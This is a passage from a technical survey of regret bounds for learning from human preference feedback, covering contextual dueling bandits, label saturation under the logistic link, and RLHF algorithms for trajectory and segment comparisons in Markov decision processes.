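If the confidence intervals hold, the best action always survives. The estimated score of any other survivor a is at most η·w(a*, a) below that of the best action, and estimation error can add the same amount again. Its true shortfall is therefore at most 2η·w(a*, a), which is at most 2η times the width of the pair played. The elliptical potential lemma from the linear case bounds the sum of these widths. Since η contains a factor κ√d, the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithms. (Saha writes κ for the smallest slope itself, so the paper divides by it.)

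The algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, CoLSTIM, chooses the two actions differently. For the first, it adds random noise to each estimated score, in proportion to that score's uncertainty, and takes the highest. The noise imitates the random utilities behind human choices, so it follows a Gumbel distribution if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The second action is the first one's strongest challenger, the action i with the highest value of

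⟨θ̂, φ(x, i) − φ(x, a)⟩ + c·w(i, a).

Suppose the first action has an estimated score of 1.0 and its two rivals have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, with bonuses c·w of 0.15 and 1.0. The rivals' values are then −0.05 and 0.2, so the learner picks the second rival, which has a lower estimated score but is less familiar. The first action's value against itself is 0, so the learner plays it twice when no rival has a value above 0.

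CoLSTIM's regret is also of order d√T, multiplied by κ and logarithmic factors, and the guarantee covers logistic, probit and other links. Bengs and colleagues observe that the noise in the first choice can be arbitrarily small. The first choice is then essentially greedy, and exploration comes from the choice of challenger.

A symmetric rule is possible too. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, choose both actions together, maximising

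⟨θ̂, φ(x, a) + φ(x, b)⟩ + β·w(a, b).

The proof compares the chosen pair with two alternatives, (a*, a) and (a*, b). Neither has a higher value than (a, b), which gives

⟨θ̂, φ(x, a*) − φ(x, b)⟩ ≤ β·w(a, b) − β·w(a*, a),

⟨θ̂, φ(x, a*) − φ(x, a)⟩ ≤ β·w(a, b) − β·w(a*, b).

Replacing θ̂ with θ* adds at most β·w(a*, b) to the first line and β·w(a*, a) to the second. Adding the two lines cancels the widths that involve a* and gives Rₜ ≤ 2β·w(a, b). This algorithm, RCDB, also tolerates an adversary who flips up to C labels after seeing the pair and the true answer. It gives less weight to comparisons with a large width, and its regret is of order κ(d√T + dC).

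With a fixed number of actions K, a second algorithm by Saha achieves regret of order κ√(dT), up to logarithms. It sorts comparisons into stages by how precisely it has already estimated each pair, and eliminates losing actions stage by stage. Saha proves a lower bound that matches this in d and T by a reduction from learning with ratings. A learner that receives noisy ratings can simulate a comparison by getting ratings for two actions in turn and reporting which is higher. If the ratings have Gumbel noise, the simulated labels follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly. A dueling algorithm with regret of lower order than √(dT) would therefore violate the known lower bound for ratings. Saha shows that the limit stays at √(dT) even if the learner can show any number of actions at once and see which one wins.

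Experiments with MaxInP have given conflicting results. In Saha's simulations with 50 actions and ten features, it had lower regret than the existing methods. With the same numbers of actions and features, Bengs and colleagues found it only slightly better than choosing pairs at random, while CoLSTIM clearly did best. They had to choose MaxInP's settings themselves because Saha did not report them, so tuning may explain part of the difference. CoLSTIM was also faster, taking about 7 seconds to choose its pairs over a whole run, compared with about 160 for MaxInP. CoLSTIM still did best when it was run assuming normal noise but the simulated noise was Gumbel.

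### Variance-dependent bounds and Thompson sampling

Labels from lopsided comparisons are less noisy than labels from near-ties. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) asks whether a regret bound can reflect this, and gives an algorithm with layered confidence sets that does so. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), its regret is of order

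d √( Σₜ σₜ² ),

where σₜ² is the variance of the label in round t. If every comparison had a gap of 5, the variance would be 0.0066 instead of 0.25, and this expression would be about six times smaller. But a gap of 5 also means a regret of at least 5 in that round. A successful learner ends up comparing near-equals, whose labels have variance close to 1/4, and the rate returns to d√T.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) adapts the optimistic variant of Thompson sampling to linear rewards and Bradley-Terry-Luce comparisons. Its bound, like those for MaxInP and CoLSTIM, is a power of T times a factor exponential in B.

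### Beating an average opponent

Some applications do not fit a model with one score per action. An action's Borda score is its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and Borda regret measures the shortfall from the highest such score. If the Bradley-Terry-Luce model holds, the action with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward. Without that model, an action that beats every other action more than half the time may not have the highest Borda score. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. A's Borda score is 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7.

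*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that Borda regret of order (dT)^(2/3) is unavoidable in its class of generalised linear models. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 46,000, while d√T is 10,000. In the example, the learner can discover B's advantage only by comparing B with C, a poor action to play.

An algorithm that explores first and then commits to one action matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If n rounds of exploration leave a loss of order d/√n per later round, the total loss is about n + Td/√n, which is smallest when n is of order (dT)^(2/3). Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm with the same rate for linear problems whose parameter changes from round to round.

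### How comparisons can escape saturation

For comparisons with B = 5, κ is about 22,000, so a regret bound of order κd√T is nearly useless. Some links allow no better bound. Di and colleagues construct a link whose slope is 1/κ even at a gap of 0, and prove that every learner has regret of order κd√T on some problem with that link. The logistic link is different because it is steepest at a gap of 0, and a good learner compares actions whose gaps are close to 0.

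Neither score in a pair can exceed the best one, so the gap between them satisfies

|r(xₜ, aₜ) − r(xₜ, bₜ)| ≤ Rₜ.

Suppose three answers have scores of 5, 4.8 and −5. Comparing the first two adds 0.2 to the regret, and the slope of the logistic function at their gap is 0.2475, almost the maximum of 0.25. Comparing the first with the third adds 10 to the regret, and the slope is 0.000045. If the feature differences have the same length, the first comparison is about 5,500 times as informative as the second.

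The argument holds only if both actions are good. If the learner compares the best action with a terrible one, the best action has zero regret, but the comparison is saturated, meaning its outcome is almost certain and so gives little information. With single thumbs-up labels, choosing good actions doesn't necessarily prevent saturation, because the labels of even the best actions may be saturated.

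Di and colleagues use this property in a version of their algorithm for the logistic link, RCDB-S. For each past pair it calculates the largest plausible gap, which is the size of the estimated gap plus a margin for error. The slope at that gap is a safe lower bound on the true slope, and RCDB-S uses it in place of 1/κ to weight the pair's feature difference. As the learner improves, the plausible gaps shrink and the weights approach 1/4. Without adversarial labels, the regret is of order

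dB^1.5 √T + d²B²(κ² + Bκ),

up to logarithms. The factor in front of √T now grows only polynomially with B.

### SI-CDB: a greedy target and an optimistic comparator

RCDB-S depends on a known feature map and on matrix calculations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, obtain a similar result for any realisable class of reward functions with values between −B and B. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works as follows in each round:

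1. Find the reward function r₁ with the smallest negative log-likelihood on past comparisons.
2. Choose the target a, the action with the highest r₁.
3. Form the confidence set of all reward functions whose negative log-likelihood is within βₜ of the minimum.
4. Choose the comparator b and a function r₂ from the confidence set that together maximise 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).
5. Play a against b and record the winner.

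Let Δ_r = r(a) − r(b), omitting the context x from the notation. Apart from a term that does not depend on b or r₂, the objective in step 4 equals r₁(b) + 2(Δ_r₁ − Δ_r₂). The first part favours a comparator with a high estimated reward, and the second favours one that might be much better, relative to the target, than r₁ predicts. For linear rewards and an ellipsoidal confidence set, this becomes an estimated score plus a bonus for the pair's width, the same form as CoLSTIM's challenger rule.

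The unusual coefficients make the regret proof work. Suppose the confidence set contains the true reward r. The pair (a*, r) was then available in step 4, so

2r(a*) − r₁(a*) − 2r(a) ≤ 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

Substitute this into the definition of regret, and use r₁(a*) ≤ r₁(a), which holds because the target is greedy. The result is

Rₜ ≤ Δ_r₁ + Δ_r − 2Δ_r₂ ≤ |Δ_r₁ − Δ_r| + 2|Δ_r − Δ_r₂|.

The unknown best action has disappeared. Both remaining errors concern the pair that the learner actually played, so the label provides evidence about them.

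The proof then divides the rounds by a threshold u, which the algorithm itself never uses.

In rounds where both errors are at most u, Rₜ is at most 3u, so the true gap is at most 3u and the estimated gaps are at most 4u. The slope is therefore at least σ′(4u), which is not small when u is moderate. An error e in the gap adds at least σ′(4u)e²/2 to the expected excess log-loss. Bounding the total excess loss and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a term proportional to √T.

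When an error exceeds u, the expected excess loss is more than u²/(2κ), even if the slope is as small as 1/κ. A function in the confidence set must fit the past well, so errors this large cannot happen often. Zhang and colleagues count them with the localised eluder dimension, which measures how many times in a row a candidate can fit all earlier comparisons and still mispredict the next one. The learner loses at most 4B in each such round.

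For linear rewards, the localised eluder dimension is of order d up to logarithms, and the regret is of order

d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

The second term is exponential in B but grows only logarithmically with T. It contains κ² because the bound on the eluder dimension for linear rewards holds only at very small losses, which requires reducing u to 1/√κ. The table gives the size of each bound for d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

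| Algorithm | √T term, B = 1 | Other term, B = 1 | √T term, B = 5 | Other term, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDB | 95,000 | none | 220 million | none |
| RCDB-S | 10,000 | 10,000 | 112,000 | 1.2 trillion |
| SI-CDB | 10,000 | 9,100 | 22,000 | 1.2 trillion |

SI-CDB's bound falls below RCDB's after about 11,000 rounds for B = 1 and about 30 trillion rounds for B = 5. When B = 5, no learner can lose more than 20 million in a million rounds, and all three bounds still exceed that maximum. The escape from saturation is a long-run result, and none of these bounds shows that a learner with large score gaps learns quickly in the early rounds.

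For linear rewards, SI-CDB improves on RCDB-S by a factor of B in the leading term but takes more computation. RCDB-S can check every pair from a finite list of actions with ordinary matrix operations. SI-CDB has to search over actions and reward functions jointly, and its guarantee assumes the search is exact. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating it with gradient steps, which the theory does not cover.

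### Changing the measure of regret

Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, avoid the exponential factor in another way. Their algorithm, POPO, compares the learner's answers with those of a fixed opponent policy, and regret is the shortfall in the probability of beating that opponent. If the opponent's answer scores −5, an answer with a score of 5 beats it 99.995% of the time and one with a score of 4 beats it 99.988% of the time. Choosing the second answer loses 1 in score but adds only 0.00008 to the regret, so errors that are hard to detect from the saturated labels add very little regret.

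A win-rate guarantee of this kind is a poor guide to reward while the opponent is weak, so a second algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent with a better policy between runs of POPO. Against an opponent that scores 4, the two answers win 73% and 50% of the time, so the loss in win rate is 0.23. By repeating this replacement, Chen and colleagues convert win-rate guarantees into reward guarantees that depend only polynomially on the range of rewards. SI-CDB bounds the cumulative shortfall in reward directly.

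### When optimism explores the wrong pair

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that VPO, an algorithm for training language models online, can compare the wrong actions even when it is optimistic about the right ones. VPO fits a reward function to the comparisons, with a bonus for functions under which some policy does much better than a fixed calibration policy. It then optimises the policy for that reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy. It draws both answers for the next comparison from the new policy.

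Their example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the calibration policy always plays the first action, and the first comparison, drawn uniformly, does not include it. The rewards of the other two actions relative to the first are then very uncertain, so optimism favours both of them. VPO keeps comparing them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the first. Its probability of playing the first action falls to e^(−r_max/β) or less, where r_max is the upper limit on rewards.

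Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 1/2 below optimal from the second round until about round e^(r_max/β)/2, so regret grows linearly over that period. They note that InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, the period would last more than 10²¹ rounds.

Drawing one of the two answers from the fixed reference policy, as the algorithms XPO and SELM do, does not always fix the problem, because saturation can occur here too. If the reference policy nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and two other answers are worth r_max and r_max − 2, both beat the reference answer almost every time, so the labels barely distinguish them. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, this rule also has a constant loss for a period that can be exponential in r_max.

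Their remedy is to let the calibration policy change. In each round, the learner compares an answer from its current policy with one from its previous policy and measures optimism relative to the current policy. The previous policy improves along with the current one, so comparisons do not stay saturated, and each comparison addresses the uncertainty that prompted it. Without the penalty, the regret is of order √T times a polynomial in the number of actions and r_max. With a penalty of weight β, it grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). The proof covers a finite list of actions with no prompts or shared features, so it does not establish the same benefit for linear rewards with many prompts.

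### Asking for fewer labels

The algorithms above request a label in every round, even when past data already identify the best action. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) introduces AURORA, an algorithm that chooses when to request one. AURORA keeps every preference function that agrees closely enough with its past predictions, and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If the list has one action, AURORA plays it twice and requests no label. Otherwise it draws two actions from the list and requests a label comparing them.

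At first AURORA draws uniformly from the list. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches order √T, it shifts towards actions with high predicted rewards. If the best action always beats the others by a score gap of at least Δ, the number of queries for linear rewards is, up to logarithms, at most of order

min( T, A³d⁵/Δ² ),

where A is the number of actions. The regret is at most of order min(√(AdT), A²d³/Δ). AURORA does not need to know Δ, and the contexts may arrive in any order.

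With five actions, ten features and Δ = 0.5, the query bound is about 50 million, so it guarantees a saving in queries only over runs longer than that many rounds. However, the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(AT) needs at least order A/Δ² queries on some problem with a gap of Δ = √(A/T). At that gap, A/Δ² equals T, so the algorithm must query in a constant fraction of all rounds.

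If some contexts contain near-ties, no useful Δ exists. The same algorithm still has a guarantee in which a threshold ε, chosen by the analyst, replaces Δ. However, the query bound then gains a term of order d/A times the square of the number of rounds with a gap below ε. With ten features and five actions, 1,000 such rounds add about 2 million to the bound.

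## Feedback on whole trajectories in Markov decision processes

People often find it easier to judge a whole trajectory than each step of it, but this feedback is harder to learn from. One label covers many steps without revealing the reward of each, so it is unclear which steps were good. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner also cannot reliably predict where a policy will lead. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) points out that most efficient reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the reward of each step, because they update the value of a state from the reward received there and the value of the next state.

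### Expected features and ordinary planning

If the features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its steps, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E_π[⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩] = ⟨θ*, φ_π⟩, with φ_π = E_π[φ(τ)].

A policy therefore resembles an action in a linear bandit, with φ_π as its feature vector. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own weight, so d = SA for S states and A actions. Each weight is then the reward of its pair, and φ_π lists how often the policy visits each pair on average.

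A learner can work out the rewards of single steps from trajectory totals if the mix of steps varies between trajectories. Suppose a reading session with six news stories and four sports stories has a total reward of 5, and one with three news stories and seven sports stories has a total of 6.5. Without noise, these totals give two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is 0.3 for a news story and 0.8 for a sports story. If every session had five of each, the learner could work out only the sum of the two rewards.

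Once the learner has an estimate θ̂, it can treat ⟨θ̂, φ(s, a)⟩ as the reward of action a in state s and plan by dynamic programming. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then moves back one step at a time, adding to each action's reward the expected value of the next state. This takes about S²AH operations, even though nine states, five actions and ten steps already give 5⁹⁰, or about 10⁶³, deterministic Markov policies.

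### Labels that give the total reward

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that sees the states and actions of each episode but only the sum of the rewards, each of which lies between 0 and 1. The learner estimates the rewards by ridge regression of these sums on the visit counts of the state-action pairs. It uses the actual counts, which it can observe exactly even if it does not know the transitions, rather than the policy's expected counts. Errors in its model of the transitions therefore do not distort the reward estimates.

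Exploration is harder than estimation. An optimistic learner would choose the policy that maximises ⟨θ̂, φ_π⟩ + β‖φ_π‖_(V⁻¹). The second term, the exploration bonus, depends on the whole policy and does not split into a sum over steps, so dynamic programming cannot solve this problem. The objective is convex in φ_π, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general.

Thompson sampling avoids this obstacle because the sampled parameter assigns a reward to every step, so the learner can plan as usual. If the learner does not know the transitions, it estimates them from past visits and adds a bonus of about H/√n to the reward of each state-action pair visited n times. Planning remains easy because each bonus applies to a single pair. The table shows the regret bounds of Efroni and colleagues over T episodes, with values for nine states, five actions, ten steps and 100 million episodes,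 ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Exploration | Transitions | Planning | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | known | hard | SAH√T | 4.5 million |
| Thompson sampling | known | ordinary | (SA)^(3/2) H√T | 30 million |
| Thompson sampling with a transition bonus | unknown | ordinary | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √T | 290 million |

With a reward label at every step and unknown transitions, the best achievable regret is of order H√(SAT), or about 670,000 in this example. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(SA) to Thompson sampling and another of √S to the unknown transitions, so seeing only totals need not account for the whole difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) cites a 2025 result with near-optimal regret for the same feedback.

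The learner needs to see the states and actions as well as the total reward. The same 2026 paper cites a proof that regret exponential in H is otherwise unavoidable in the worst case. Estimating the rewards also has an advantage over adjusting the policy directly by gradient steps on the totals, which Efroni and colleagues note can need a number of samples exponential in H when exploration is difficult.

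### One yes-or-no label per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the total reward with a binary label for the whole trajectory. In the paper's example, a robot folds clothes. It is hard to say how much each movement contributed, but easy to check whether the clothes are folded at the end. The label is 1 with probability σ(⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩), and the learner tries to maximise the expected number of 1s.

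This objective can require a policy that depends on earlier steps, even when the score is a sum over steps. Suppose the first half of a session ends with a score of 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the second half starts from the same state in both cases. The site can then show a familiar story, which adds 0, or a surprising one, which adds 2 or −2 with equal probability.

| Score so far | Chance of a thumbs-up, familiar story | Chance of a thumbs-up, surprising story |
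|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The best policy chooses the safe story when it is ahead and the risky one when it is behind, which gets a thumbs-up 54.5% of the time. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, which is the same in both cases, so it gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time whatever it chooses. If the goal were to maximise the expected score, the two stories would be equally good in both cases and memory would not help.

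The algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues fits θ̂ by penalised maximum likelihood and estimates the transitions from visit counts. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected label under those estimates, after adding one bonus for uncertainty about θ* and another for each rarely visited pair. If whole-trajectory features have length at most 1, the regret is of order

( H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2)) ) √T,

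plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. For d = 10 and B = 1, κ is about 5, and the part of the bound that comes from estimating θ* is about 7,100√T. The bound therefore falls below T, the most a learner could lose, only after at least 50 million episodes.

Finding the optimistic policy may be intractable because the search covers every policy with memory. Chatterji and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for features that add up over steps. The history then matters only through running totals, such as the score so far, which dynamic programming can track approximately. The algorithm also assumes that features from different steps are orthogonal and that some policy can explore each direction of feature space. It plays an exploratory policy in episode t with probability t^(−1/3), or about 15,000 times in the first million episodes. Its regret over T episodes grows like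 T^(2/3) instead of √T.

### Comparing two trajectories

In the model of Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner runs two policies in each round and receives one bit that records which trajectory a person prefers. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate the expected features φ_π of any policy. Their algorithm, LPbRL, then applies the MaxInP rule to policies instead of actions. It eliminates policies that another clearly beats, and runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions that past data cover badly. Regret depends on expected features, but each label depends on the trajectories that happened to occur, so the proof also shows that the information matrix built from expected feature differences is at most about twice the matrix built from observed ones, plus a term that grows only logarithmically.

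If L is the largest norm of a trajectory's feature vector, the regret is of order (κ + LB)d√T, up to logarithms. The numbers of states and actions do not appear because the transitions are known and only θ* is uncertain. The regret depends on the horizon H through L, which can grow linearly with H, and through κ, which can grow exponentially.

When the learner does not know the transitions, LPbRL uses expected features under its estimated transitions and eliminates policies more cautiously. The theorem for this case gives regret of order

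κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

The paper's abstract states the bound differently. With nine states, five actions, ten steps, ten features, a million rounds and κ = 5, the last two terms total about 4 million, while κd√T is 50,000. The terms for learning where actions lead can therefore dominate the bound when saturation is mild.

LPbRL is mainly a proof that learning is possible. Because φ(τ) may describe the trajectory as a whole, LPbRL searches over policies with memory. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁶⁸² such deterministic policies, or about 10²⁰⁵. Even when φ(τ) is a sum of per-step features, dynamic programming cannot find the pair of policies whose expected features differ most.

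*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extends learning from trajectory comparisons to general function classes. It measures regret by how much the best policy's probability of beating each of the learner's policies exceeds 1/2. Pacchiano and colleagues show that regret in probabilities and regret in scores differ by at most a constant factor if L and B are at most 1. The two can differ greatly when score gaps are large.

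In dueling bandits, a learner can avoid saturation by comparing two good actions, whose scores are close. Random transitions make this less effective for trajectories, because two runs of the same policy can have very different total rewards. If each of 100 steps earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7. At a gap of 7, the better trajectory is preferred 99.9% of the time, so the label provides little information about θ* even though both policies are equally good.

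### Splitting an episode into segments

A labeller could also judge parts of a trajectory, such as one junction in a drive. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m segments of equal length and gives the learner one label per segment. Each label covers the whole trajectory when m = 1 and a single step when m = H. Rewards lie between −r_max and r_max. The goal is to maximise expected total reward, so Markov policies are sufficient.

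For thumbs-up labels, their algorithm SegBiTS fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, draws a random parameter around the estimate and plans as usual. Its regret bound grows like √T and contains the factor

exp( H·r_max/(2m) ).

With H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is 148 for m = 1 and 2.7 for m = 5. It is larger for m = 1 because the logistic curve saturates. A whole episode can score up to 10, where the slope of the curve is 0.000045, while a fifth of an episode can score at most 2, where the slope is 0.105. The other factors in the bound, including S³, A³ and H², are also large, but they do not grow exponentially.

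Du and colleagues prove that the exponential factor is nearly unavoidable. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, and once T is large enough, every algorithm has regret of at least order

exp( (1/2 − c)H·r_max/m ) √(SAmT)

on some problem. In their construction, the right first action leads to a state that earns r_max at every remaining step, and any other action leads to one that earns (1 − ε)r_max. If r_max is large, almost every segment gets a thumbs-up in both cases.

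The same construction also shows why more segments do not always help. With m segments, the information about ε in one episode is (H·r_max)²σ′(H·r_max/m)/m. For H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, this is 0.0045 with one segment, 2.1 with five and 1.2 with twenty. Once the labels are no longer saturated, a finer division shrinks the difference to be detected from each label but leaves each label about as noisy. Labelling more segments also takes more time, so five labels per episode would be better here than twenty.

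When each label is the sum of the rewards in a segment, saturation cannot occur and m hardly matters. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order SA√(HT) and a lower bound of order √(SAHT), neither of which depends on m except through logarithmic factors. They explain that a finer division gives more labels but each covers fewer steps, and these effects roughly cancel when estimating an episode's total reward. They conclude that the optimal regret does not depend on m. However, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), so an effect of m smaller than that factor is still possible.

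For m = 1, the upper bound improves on that of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H. The improvement comes from an initial phase of planned exploration, which chooses policies to maximise the data in the direction that has the least. The algorithm is optimistic and takes too much computation for large problems.

Simulations with episodes of 100 steps and r_max = 0.5 agree with both results. For thumbs-up labels, Du and colleagues used nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes, and averaged 20 runs. Regret fell rapidly as m increased from 1 to 100, especially steeply between m = 1 and m = 20, where the exponential factor falls from 72 billion to 3.5. For summed rewards, with three states and 1,000 episodes, regret was almost the same for small values of m and slightly lower for large ones.

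### Linear Markov decision processes

The results so far for unknown transitions depend on S and A, which are useless measures when most states occur only once. A linear Markov decision process extends the linear assumption from rewards to transitions:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩ and P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨ν(s′), φ(s, a)⟩,

where ν(s′) is an unknown vector for each possible next state. For any function V of the next state, its expected value is then

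E[V(s′) | s, a] = ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩, with w = Σ V(s′)ν(s′).

The learner can therefore work backwards from the last step without estimating ν, regressing the value of the next state on the features of the current state and action. This method is called least-squares value iteration. Each regression has d unknown weights, regardless of the number of states.

If the learner sees a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, the best achievable regret over T episodes is of order d√(H³T), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, H = 10 and a million episodes, that is about 316,000 out of a possible 10 million. If the learner sees only each episode's total reward, *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm whose regret is still of order √T times a polynomial in d and H. The algorithm randomises least-squares value iteration using an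 ensemble of value estimates.

The assumption on transitions is strong. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2023 result that the number of features this assumption requires can grow with the number of states. When it does, the bound still depends on S.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

A comparison carries less information than two reward labels. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that an existing algorithm for numeric rewards can nevertheless learn from comparisons, through an interface that supplies it with estimated rewards. The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and a fixed reference trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

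1. If all plausible functions nearly agree on the reward gap between τ and τ₀, return that gap without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, ask for many comparisons between τ and τ₀ and calculate how often τ wins.
3. Return the score gap at which the link function gives that winning rate, and discard reward functions that do not fit the result.

Every returned reward is shifted by the reward of τ₀, which does not change which policy is best. For a linear reward with d features, the number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/g², where g is the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The number of episodes is the same as with numeric rewards.

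Suppose that people compare single steps in a problem with nine states (S), five actions (A) and ten steps (H). To find a policy within 1 of the best total, the learner needs about H³SA = 45,000 episodes and κ²H²S²A² comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ ≈ 5 for single steps, so the learner needs about 5 million comparisons. If people instead compare whole trajectories whose totals differ by up to 10, κ rises to 22,000 and κ² grows by a factor of about 19 million. The interface then also returns one number per trajectory, so the algorithm must be able to learn from totals.

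Comparisons with the fixed reference can saturate, as they can in XPO and SELM. Noiseless labels would also be a problem. Suppose one policy always produces a middling trajectory, and another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. Noiseless comparisons give the order of the three trajectories but not whether the middling one is worth 0.4 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the learner cannot tell which policy is better. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link's slope has no positive lower bound, or if the learner does not know which of two links is correct.

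Learning the whole reward function in advance would avoid interrupting the algorithm for labels. Wang and colleagues object that, without a good existing dataset, the exploration this requires is at least as hard as the original problem. Lee and co-authors analyse a method of this kind, which gathers exploratory trajectories before requesting any labels, and prove that it needs fewer labels than earlier methods when rewards are linear and transitions are unknown.

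Adapting the algorithm can also reduce the number of labels. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a version that fits comparisons directly by maximum likelihood improves the dependence on the complexity of the reward class from cubic to linear. Ranking several trajectories at once would save more labels, because comparisons between separate pairs in a ranking are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. The interface could then put many copies of the same two trajectories in one ranking and count each pair as a new comparison. Wang and colleagues doubt that a real person would rank identical copies independently.

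### Randomised exploration with fewer labels

The interface leads to a good final policy but does not bound the regret along the way. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, bound regret, computation and the number of labels together for linear Markov decision processes. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, does the following in each round:

1. Fit the reward weights to past comparisons by maximum likelihood, and draw a random parameter around the estimate. The spread reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories.
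2. Run least-squares value iteration with the drawn reward, adding random noise to each regression. Where the data are too sparse to predict future reward, use the largest possible value instead.
3. Run the policy that is greedy for these values, together with the greedy policy from the previous round.
4. Draw pairs of reward parameters from the distribution in step 1 and calculate how much they disagree about the reward gap between the two trajectories. Ask for a label only if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

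Drawing the parameter at random replaces the bonus that made optimistic planning hard, since each drawn parameter defines an ordinary reward function. Using the previous round's policy as the opponent adds little regret in the analysis, because the opponents' total regret is nearly the same as that of the learner's own policies, delayed by one round. This choice also makes the learner less likely to compare two almost identical trajectories, which can happen when both come from one policy that has become nearly deterministic.

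If whole-trajectory features have length at most 1, and γ = √(κ + B²), the regret is of order

εT√d + d³H^(5/2) γ√T + d^(17/2) H^(11/2) γ³,

and the number of labels is of order d⁴γ⁴/ε². The threshold sets the balance between the two. Counting only powers of T, a million rounds with ε = T^(−1/2) lead to a regret of 1,000 and a million labels. With ε = T^(−1/4), the regret is about 32,000 and the number of labels is 1,000. The other factors are far from negligible: for d = H = 10, the last term of the regret bound alone exceeds 10¹⁴. The result establishes that all three costs can be polynomial, but it does not suggest how many rounds a practical system needs.

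The table covers the methods that learn from comparisons, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. In it, ε is the permitted suboptimality for the interface and the threshold in step 4 for PR-LSVI.

| Method | Main assumptions | Planning | Guarantee | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL, Pacchiano and colleagues | known transitions, linear trajectory score | search over policies | regret (κ + LB)d√T | one per round |
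| Interface, Wang and colleagues | table of states, comparisons of single steps | ordinary | suboptimality ε after H³SA/ε² episodes | κ²H²S²A²/ε² |
| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun | linear rewards and transitions | ordinary, with random noise | regret εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T | d⁴γ⁴/ε² |

Later work has reduced the power of d in the regret bound. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also explores by random draws, but leaves planning to a separate reinforcement learning algorithm, treated as an oracle. Its regret is of order √(κd³T), compared with the d³√(κT) it quotes for Wu and Sun. At d = 10, the factors in d are about 32 and 1,000.

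Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, a 2026 conference paper, prove a √T guarantee for trajectory comparisons with general classes of functions. For linear Markov decision processes, their bound is

dH√T · max( H^(3/2), 1/κ ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. It appears to be a slope of the link, so in the notation used so far the maximum would be that of H^(3/2) and κ. The cost of saturation then disappears from the bound whenever κ is below H^(3/2). For H = 10 this means κ below about 32, or total rewards that differ by at most 3.4. The bound is then H times the best rate for per-step rewards, if both use the same scale of rewards. If totals can differ by 10, κ is 22,000 and the bound for d = 10 and a million rounds is about 2 billion, far more than any learner could lose. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less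 efficient than numeric rewards. As a statement about how regret grows with d and T, the theorem supports this, but not for long episodes with strongly saturated labels.

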